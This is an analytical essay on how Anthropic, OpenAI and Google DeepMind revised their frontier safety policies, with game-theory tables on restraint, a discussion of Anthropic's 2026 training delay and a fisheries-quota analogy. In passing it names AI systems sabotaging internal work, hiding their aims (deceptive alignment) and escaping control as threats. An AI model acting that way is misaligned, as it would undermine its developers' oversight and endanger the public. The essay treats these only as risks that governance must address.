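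Anthropic made a reasonable trade when it gave up its fixed tests but accepted the burden of showing that each model was below the thresholds. The 2026 rewrite then removed that burden without bringing back the fixed tests. Each change looks sensible next to the version before it, but together they took away a test that outsiders could check and gave them nothing lasting in return.

In March 2025, between those two revisions, Anthropic said it was dropping another commitment. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which it did less than two months later. That review is useful, but it doesn't require Anthropic to decide how it will test for the next threshold. The March version also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that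 could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

### Which thieves the security standard covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

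Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without filters, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make that possible. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. For the threshold on automated AI research, its main worry was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

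The point about jailbreaks is good, because they can spread in an afternoon, whereas few terrorists know anyone at an AI company. But a small number of employees can still pose a large risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people could take the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5 percent a year. If that person publishes the weights, anyone can get the model without filters. Anthropic gave no estimate of this kind.

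The timing is a stronger reason for doubt. Anthropic had already reviewed in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and its argument for the change doesn't depend on anything it learned afterwards. Unless its security could already stop these insiders, in which case it gained little by leaving them out, the revision let Anthropic meet its standard without improving its security. Outsiders can't tell which was the case. A rule against changing the standard for models already under assessment would have required Anthropic to make the argument earlier or apply the old standard to Claude Opus 4.

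### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Under wording close to the old version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new version, the model must be able to replace scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes must be able to use the model to do the whole job, from design to release, without the leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred.

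The new wording is stricter about harm, which now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, so the threshold covers some weapons it may have missed before. It is looser about the model's contribution, because "significantly help" has become "functionally substitute", which is harder to meet. A model that saved an expert team a year of work on a very deadly weapon, but left one essential step to a specialist, could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. A model that replaced the specialist entirely, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, could meet the new threshold but not the old one.

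Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be true, since a threshold that identifies the missing ingredient is easier to test than one that depends on the word "significantly". But Anthropic cited no new study, so outsiders can't tell what it had learned.

It isn't clear whether a model was close to the threshold. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, included this capability among potential advances "in the next few months", in text that appears to date from February. The Roadmap still used the old kind of wording on 19 October, nearly five months after the revision. However, Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding this threshold, because its plan for a model that crosses it is to extend existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying ways of making such weapons, and advise policymakers.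 This makes a commercial motive less likely, but the evidence is still missing.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap with its 2026 rewrite. It describes the entries as public goals, which are weaker than commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old entries, lets readers check that pledge.

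| Goal | Original target | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| List what an isolated research environment would need, and estimate the cost | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly met |
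| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met and then retired |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside participants in its bug bounties do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

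This is a fairly good record. The last goal is the most impressive, because Anthropic had set a test in February that it could have failed. It ran an automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it reported enough detail for others to ask sensible questions.

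The postponed goal shows how little the pledge rules out. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, explaining that other security improvements would do more good in the meantime. That may well have been true, but a company that falls behind can nearly always say its staff were doing something more useful, so it never has to admit that it couldn't carry out its plan.

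The work turned out to be worth finishing. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical security, which was part of the original goal.

The revision to the Constitution goal is closer to drift. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of an internal change. In July, it said the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the changed text, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 April, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 June. If it never deployed such a model, there would be no deadline. There is a case for this, since the public has less reason to care about a draft that no deployed model was trained on, but the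 promise is still looser than before.

Anthropic retired the goal in October. It had tested its arguments about the model's behaviour less extensively than it intended. Its routine checks of training data samples against the Constitution had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it had stopped doing them, and a later check also found nothing.

That result could mean that the data were clean or the checks were poor. Anthropic could find out by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the checks caught. If they caught nearly all of them, stopping would be a justified revision. Anthropic's published account mentions no such trial.

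Retiring the goal also left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, one of its four subjects, at least until Anthropic decides which goals would work best. Meanwhile, the company added two policy goals and extended its main security goal to cover datacentres and computing platforms.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic could keep every promise in the new policy and still have made almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The Roadmap doesn't change that, because missing one of its goals never requires Anthropic to hold back a model. But it leaves a record of what Anthropic planned and when the plan changed, including a typing error in a date. A dated archive of old wording is more useful for detecting drift than a well-written current text.

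### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

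OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the framework covers only severe harms of a particular kind, and persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned instead to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and to watch for violations after release.

This has some merit. Persuasion is hard to measure, and most of the harm from propaganda builds up slowly enough for people to respond. Staff would also give less attention to a framework that covers every social problem than to one about a few disasters.

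In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was unconvinced and pointed to the old definition of the "Critical" level, which a model would have reached if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not adapt to that even with warning, and that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. Mowshowitz also consulted OpenAI's o3 model, which called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the objection about persuasion is sound, because a model that persuasive could cause severe harm by almost any definition.

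The terms of service limit what customers may do with a model. The category OpenAI removed limited which models it could release, so the terms don't replace it. OpenAI could have left election leaflets to the terms of service and kept the Critical level for the extreme case.

The subject returned thirteen months later, in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice lists manipulation among the risks developers should consider, so the new tiers don't prove that OpenAI had changed its mind. OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Still, including manipulation weakens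 the idea that it was unsuitable for a framework of this kind.

### OpenAI's release rule and its next framework

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if the company had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

The two ratings measure different things, so this change may be a smaller retreat than it sounds. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong filters could have counted as medium. In 2025 OpenAI began to rate the model's capabilities alone and then decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The same model with the same filters might pass under both rules. The main loss is that the framework no longer specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable and leaves that decision to OpenAI's leaders.

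OpenAI released o3 the day after it published the new framework, and o3 was the first model it assessed under the new rules. Outsiders therefore had no time to object to the new rules before OpenAI relied on them, though this doesn't show that o3 would have failed the old ones.

OpenAI has since gone well beyond the text. In August 2026 it described stricter isolation for code that models write, and monitoring of all trial-and-error training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any large training run of this kind before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

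This is the opposite of drift, and the rules may be better if staff try them before they are written down. But until OpenAI includes the new safeguards in a published commitment, it can drop them without revising anything.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's changes have mostly made its framework stricter. The first version, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides aims its developers would not want, but no longer treated autonomy as a separate subject (Google DeepMind, 2025).

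In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. DeepMind also "sharpened" its other thresholds to identify the most critical threats, which could mean it made them clearer or narrower. It did not list the old and new wordings, so readers have to compare the documents to find out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, adds "tracked capability levels", which a model reaches before the existing critical ones. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources carry out a chemical or biological attack now needs a risk assessment and suitable safeguards even if the likely harm is "significant but not severe".

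The same version recommends stronger security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The added measures may include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-funded groups. Google DeepMind argues that theft of a model's weights could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are so hard to defend against. Anthropic made almost the opposite argument eleven months earlier to justify excluding more insiders. The two companies define thresholds and insiders differently, so both could be right, but neither has published the estimate of theft that would help settle the question.

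Google DeepMind can still relax these measures case by case. The security levels are recommendations, and the company can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate. It also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may move the threshold if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It can also make alerts trigger earlier if progress is faster than expected. A bad alert threshold needs correcting, but it would be safer to use the new one only for the next model.

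### How outsiders have compared the versions

Outside reviewers have used several methods, and each detects a different kind of change. METR's *Common Elements* compares twelve companies' policies by sorting passages by subject. It shows which companies have made a given kind of promise, but not whether the promise has become weaker. The 2025 study that scored twelve companies' policies as percentages has a similar limit, because a single score can't show whether a company's policy is getting stronger or weaker.

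GovAI compared Anthropic's 2026 rewrite with the previous policy. Its first reaction was "rather negative", partly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it also found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. That is an important point in Anthropic's favour, but the rewrite could still have loosened the policy a good deal, because a scaling commitment is mostly about safeguards for models that don't exist yet. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's comparison of the framework's last two versions, found that the newer one added earlier tracking of some risks and a higher security standard.

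Mowshowitz critiques the new texts passage by passage, which is good for finding loopholes. A critic reading this way is likely to spend more time on what a company removed than on what it added. None of these methods systematically checks whether the evidence a company cites supports each change, and the companies often cite too little for anyone to check.

### Do companies loosen their rules near deadlines?

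The companies have a good case that many of the changes fixed real defects. They wrote their first commitments before anyone had tried to follow one, and a rule's faults often appear only when staff apply it. Anthropic's early tests were rushed, its preset tests went out of date, and OpenAI's old ratings mixed a model's abilities with the quality of its safeguards. Companies also have an innocent reason to revise just before a release, which is when they read the rules most closely. Several revisions tightened the commitments, including when Anthropic added separate thresholds for AI research and state weapons programmes.

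Critics can point to the timing of these revisions. Anthropic narrowed its standard to exclude more insiders eight days before first applying it, and postponed a Roadmap goal ten days before the deadline. It also changed its AI research threshold a week before the cutoff for a Risk Report. OpenAI published its new framework a day before releasing o3.

These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because AI companies are nearly always about to release something. Four changes in the table clearly loosened a commitment, and three of them came within a month before a notable release, counting the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed the October 2024 revision by a week. If each company made a notable release every three months, a revision on a random date would have a one in three chance of falling in the month before one, and the chance of at least three out of four doing so would be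 11 percent. If releases came every two months, that chance would be 31 percent. The calculation assumes that the four changes are independent and doesn't settle which releases count as notable, and both could easily change the result.

Reading the rules closely before a release should also reveal ones that are too lax about as often as ones that are too strict, unless most of the early rules were too strict. So it would help to know whether companies tighten their rules before releases as often as they loosen them. The record is mixed. OpenAI greatly strengthened its safeguards in August 2026, shortly before releasing Astra, but it had just had a serious security incident. Google DeepMind tightened its rules in revisions that looked scheduled and followed no obvious crisis.

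There are too few cases, from only three companies, to show how often companies drift or whether one is more honest than the others. Anthropic has the most entries in the table partly because it revises often and explains more of what it changes. A company that changed its practices without telling anyone would look better in the table. The revisions also influence one another, because the companies read each other's policies and compete for the same customers.

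Even one case shows that a company can narrow a security standard days before applying it, with no new evidence and without breaking its own rules. The lack of evidence is more worrying than the timing, because none of the four loosenings came with a published study that could have led to a stricter rule instead. OpenAI's next framework will be a useful further case because OpenAI is writing it after a model has already crossed the company's highest threshold.

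## Keeping a commitment that competitors do not share

Notice periods and caps can protect a commitment from a company's own impatience, but they don't answer the objection that holding back achieves nothing if a competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for removing its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model anyway.

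### When restraint pays

Suppose two AI companies can each either show restraint, by finishing their safeguards before training a more capable model, or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company by its own standards, counting both profit and safety. Company A's number comes first.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
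| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A does better by doing the same, because it values the lower risk more than the extra sales. If B races, A does better by racing too, because if it held back alone, it would lose its customers and influence, and the public would still face the danger from B's model. Both companies would prefer that both show restraint, but each may race because it fears that the other will. This is a collective action problem, in which a group does worse than it could because no member can fix the situation alone.

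If B restrains itself with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better for A only if *p* is above two thirds.

A conditional promise ("we will hold back if you do") requires A to have a way to find out what B is doing. A can't rely on B's word, because a company that plans to race also gains if its competitor holds back. Suppose A starts out 50 percent confident in B and sends an inspector. A restrained company passes the inspection 90 percent of the time, and a racing company hides its work well enough to pass 30 percent of the time. A pass then raises A's confidence to 75 percent, which is enough for A to hold back. If a racing company could pass half the time, A's confidence would rise only to 64 percent, and A would still race. With these numbers, the inspection has to catch at least 55 percent of racing companies.

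It also has to happen early. If A learns what B was doing only when B releases a model, A has already lost months.

Inspection may not be enough if the temptation to race is greater. If racing against a restrained competitor were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did. A conditional promise could then work only if breaking it carried a penalty, or if the other company could detect a breach and respond so quickly that the gain didn't last.

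It is unclear which situation AI companies are in. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Their agreement fits the first table, but a company that intended to race would also have reason to agree.

### The promise Anthropic removed

In version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.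 It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy had only a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

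Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite:

- It was often unclear whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act.
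- The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulating safety.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND had described its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible".

This is why Anthropic divided version 3.0 into plans for itself and recommendations for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

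The rewrite also reversed the default. As GovAI points out, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competitors are clearly careless in 20 percent of cases, clearly careful in 10 percent, and hard to judge in the other 70 percent. Ignoring cases where Anthropic has a clear lead, the strong safeguards would apply 80 percent of the time under the old default and 10 percent under the new one.

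### Three commitments about competitors

Version 3.0 includes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in the February text meant those past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
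| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

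None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous case. A single secretive competitor can prevent the second commitment from applying. If there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each meets the commitment's condition, it can be only about 66 percent sure that all four do (0.9⁴, assuming they behave independently).

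Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. But a competitor can't respond to a conditional promise if it doesn't know what would satisfy the condition. Anthropic could say what evidence it would accept, such as confirmation from a named outside group that a competitor's weights are secure to a given standard and that the competitor has no larger training run under way. A competitor that wanted both companies to slow down would then know what to provide.

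### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it partly by arguing that the old promise discouraged honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to either stop or build safeguards that it thought no company could build alone. Everyone assessing the model therefore had a reason to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. A company that can call its model dangerous and explain why it is going ahead is more likely to tell the public the truth.

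Karnofsky also argued that a completely new kind of policy should be expected to change a lot, and that its authors had hoped for government action that never came. In 2024, he had suggested that such commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer was close to building more capable models.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and competition was the most predictable reason it would. Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the promise. Critics recall employees describing the policy as binding, and some say people chose jobs partly because of it. If a company can drop a condition before it applies, the condition never constrained the company. GovAI adds that a real pause would have credibly warned governments and other companies, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies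 deployment anyway would get much less attention.

The earlier texts support the critics on what Anthropic promised. Karnofsky called the change a move away from "implied unilateral commitments", but Anthropic explicitly promised in version 2.2 that in certain circumstances "we will pause training". That promise was narrower than many readers assumed.

The texts support Karnofsky on the exits, because they included both the footnote and a procedure for changing the policy. But Anthropic used its general power to revise and doesn't seem to have relied on the footnote. It said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, although that situation differed slightly from the one in the footnote. So Anthropic broke none of its own rules, but it withdrew an explicit promise before any competitor had forced the choice.

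Anthropic's argument that some safeguards are impossible is weaker than it looks. RAND published its judgement on SL5 in 2024, and Anthropic cited that report in version 2.2 while keeping the promise. The next security level in the old policy was also closer to SL4, which is very demanding but less so than SL5, though Anthropic said the higher research threshold might need more than that.

The record partly supports the argument about honesty. In May 2025, under the old promise, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards even though it was unsure it needed them, but those safeguards were manageable. It declared the AI research threshold met only after it had dropped the promise, as Karnofsky's argument would predict, although by then it also had a prospectus to keep accurate. Even without the promise, its public statements were not fully frank, as the vague wording of its August Risk Report showed.

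Anthropic's reasons for the change mostly concerned competitors, politics and the difficulty of complying. It did not present evidence that the risk was lower than it had thought, so the change counts as drift under the definition used here. The change could still have been the better choice if pausing while competitors continued would have made the world less safe. That depends on what competitors would do, and Anthropic published no forecast that others could check.

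GovAI considered three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. It preferred the third because it thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company won't keep. Anthropic could also have kept the old default and tightened the exception, for example by requiring evidence about a named competitor, approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and an expiry date. If the safeguards were out of reach, Anthropic would have had to keep renewing the exception, but it would have had to show each time that a competitor was still careless.

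### Marginal risk

The footnote relied on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what other developers already impose. This measure is reasonable because one more filter may protect nobody if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model.

But every company can make the argument at once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models without filters, and criminals need only one of them. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent a year if any of the models lacks filters, and zero if they all have them. If only one company adds filters, the risk doesn't change, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they impose a risk of 5 percent.

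The argument works less well for accidents, because a competitor's badly trained model doesn't make anyone else's safer. Suppose five companies each have a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 4.9 percent, and each company adds about 0.96 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one. The argument also fails for a company whose model is clearly the most capable, because criminals can't get the same help elsewhere.

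In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This partly solves the problem, because five such reports would at least reveal the shared 5 percent. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The extra approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is required only if that argument plays a major role.

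These requirements are stricter than the old footnote. But Anthropic's executives can present a decision as resting mainly on benefits or low absolute risk, and then the extra approval isn't required.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to adjust to competitors in their 2025 frameworks.

| Policy | What a competitor has to do | Limits on the company's response |
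|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and pose a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
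| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | None specified in the clause |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, since the strongest measures are only recommendations | Publish the marginal risk analysis, with extra approval if it plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited. Because the company must announce the change, outsiders would know when it had used the clause, and the duty to stay more protective than the competitor sets a minimum. If two companies followed this rule, neither could use the other as an excuse to fall below that minimum.

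One careless outsider could still lead both of them to weaken their safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the outsider at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the outsider. The condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but it has the same weakness as other marginal arguments. If criminals can already use the outsider's model, OpenAI may correctly judge that weakening its own filters adds little risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has confirmed the facts.

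Google DeepMind recommends some protections for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. It has good reason for this, since some protections do little for society unless every relevant company has them. But this condition doesn't specify how many companies must fail to adopt the protections, how Google DeepMind would find out, or whether it would tell anyone that it had changed its plans. Anthropic's 2026 policy moved closer to this approach, but it requires more explanation from the company.

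### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Amodei announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry had to move slowly enough to stay safe.

| Measure | Length | Condition for ending it |
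|---|---|---|
| Delay in training the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones | 14 days after training | The 14 days have passed |

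News reports partly conflated the first two measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay in releasing the latest model. But in the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei applied the six weeks to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its weights.

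Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The 14-day wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for a law. Suppose a company needs 90 days to develop each generation of models and cannot start until it is allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 percent. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40 percent, and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that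 Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

### A race to the top

Amodei's answer to the collective action problem is a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them to keep up. Amodei tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

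In the first table, this would raise the value of holding back alone. If that value rose from 0 to 2.5, a company would do better to hold back even when its competitor races, because racing too would get it only 2. Anthropic would then not need a promise or an inspector.

Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but this may not mean that investors reward restraint. They may have been reacting to other news, including rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption, or may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful. A rise on one morning also doesn't show what a long delay would cost if a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

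In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic pulls competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. This is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei accepts the tension, because a leading company can influence others more but also speeds up the field. Amodei also concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying in front.

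### Discretion and obligation

The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without having promised to. None of the three commitments about competitors clearly required it. Anthropic could hardly claim a secure lead, since Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest model's progress, according to Constantin. Anthropic also used its discretion to adopt a waiting period that neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 required, which let it respond to a problem that its written rules had not covered.

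The delay can't show that discretion replaces what Anthropic removed. A pause until Anthropic had the security version 2.2 required at the higher research threshold could have lasted much longer than six weeks. Training can now resume on a set date, but Amodei's paragraph announcing the delay gives no measurable standard for resuming. According to CyberScoop, Amodei said Anthropic can extend the delay "if we are not satisfied", so the company will judge both its progress and how much progress is enough.

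It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but employees could disagree about when the next run would otherwise have started. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by publishing its training schedule beforehand or letting an outsider verify how it was using its computers. Moving more than 100 people may be better evidence of a real sacrifice than the delay, because it is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

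If competitors are about three months behind, six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead, so Amodei may be right to call it "very substantial". But Anthropic chose when to hold back, and it did so after OpenAI had paused its own largest training run that summer and both companies' leaders had called for a slower pace. Holding back is easier then than when a competitor has just released a better model and customers are leaving. An obligation matters most in that harder case, which Anthropic hasn't faced since it removed the promise.

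Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until Anthropic does, it can drop them without revising its policy, as OpenAI can with its newer safeguards. January will be a better test, especially if Anthropic's safeguards are late and a competitor has pulled ahead. Before then, Anthropic could publish the security and alignment tests it must pass to begin training, which would make the result easier to judge.

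## Outside checks on those who revise

In January, Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to resume training. AI companies have also judged the evidence themselves for nearly all their past revisions. Fisheries managers have tried both letting officials with an interest in the catch choose the limit and requiring those officials to stay at or below a number that scientists recommend.

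### Ministers and scientists

Every December, fisheries ministers from the European Union's member states set the next year's quotas for most stocks in the north-east Atlantic. Scientists advise them on how much the fleets can safely catch, but the ministers have been able to set quotas higher than that. A 2016 study in *Marine Policy* by Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the quotas with the advice for 2001 to 2015. The ministers exceeded the advice about seven times in ten, and set quotas 20 percent above it on average.

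A minister who wins a larger quota helps fishermen at home straight away but harms every country's fleet in later years. If a stock can replace 20,000 tonnes a year and ministers allow a catch of 24,000, the stock shrinks by 4,000 tonnes in the first year and may then produce fewer young.

In the United States, eight regional councils draw up catch limits, and many of their members work in fishing. Since Congress changed the law in 2006, a council's limit may not exceed the level its scientific committee recommends. Before that, opponents of a high quota had to persuade a judge that it was unreasonable. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl, 2014) describes a quota that a federal court rejected in 2000 because it had only an 18 percent chance of restoring the stock.

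American fish stocks have done fairly well since the change. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which oversees the councils, counted 41 stocks as subject to overfishing in 2007, or 17 percent of those it could assess. In 2023 it counted 21, or 6 percent. About 50 depleted stocks recovered between 2000 and 2023.

Other factors besides the 2006 rule contributed to the improvement. Congress had required plans to rebuild depleted stocks ten years earlier, several fisheries gave fishermen individual quotas around the same time, and ocean conditions also affect how many young fish survive. Europe improved too, without a binding rule. The ministers' average excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015. According to the EU's scientific advisers, the share of assessed north-east Atlantic stocks that fleets were fishing too hard fell from about 75 percent to about 40 percent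 over roughly the decade to 2018. A 2013 reform had set a legal deadline of 2020 for ending overfishing, and fleets had shrunk. Quotas also differ from catches, because a fleet may not fill its quota or may throw fish back.

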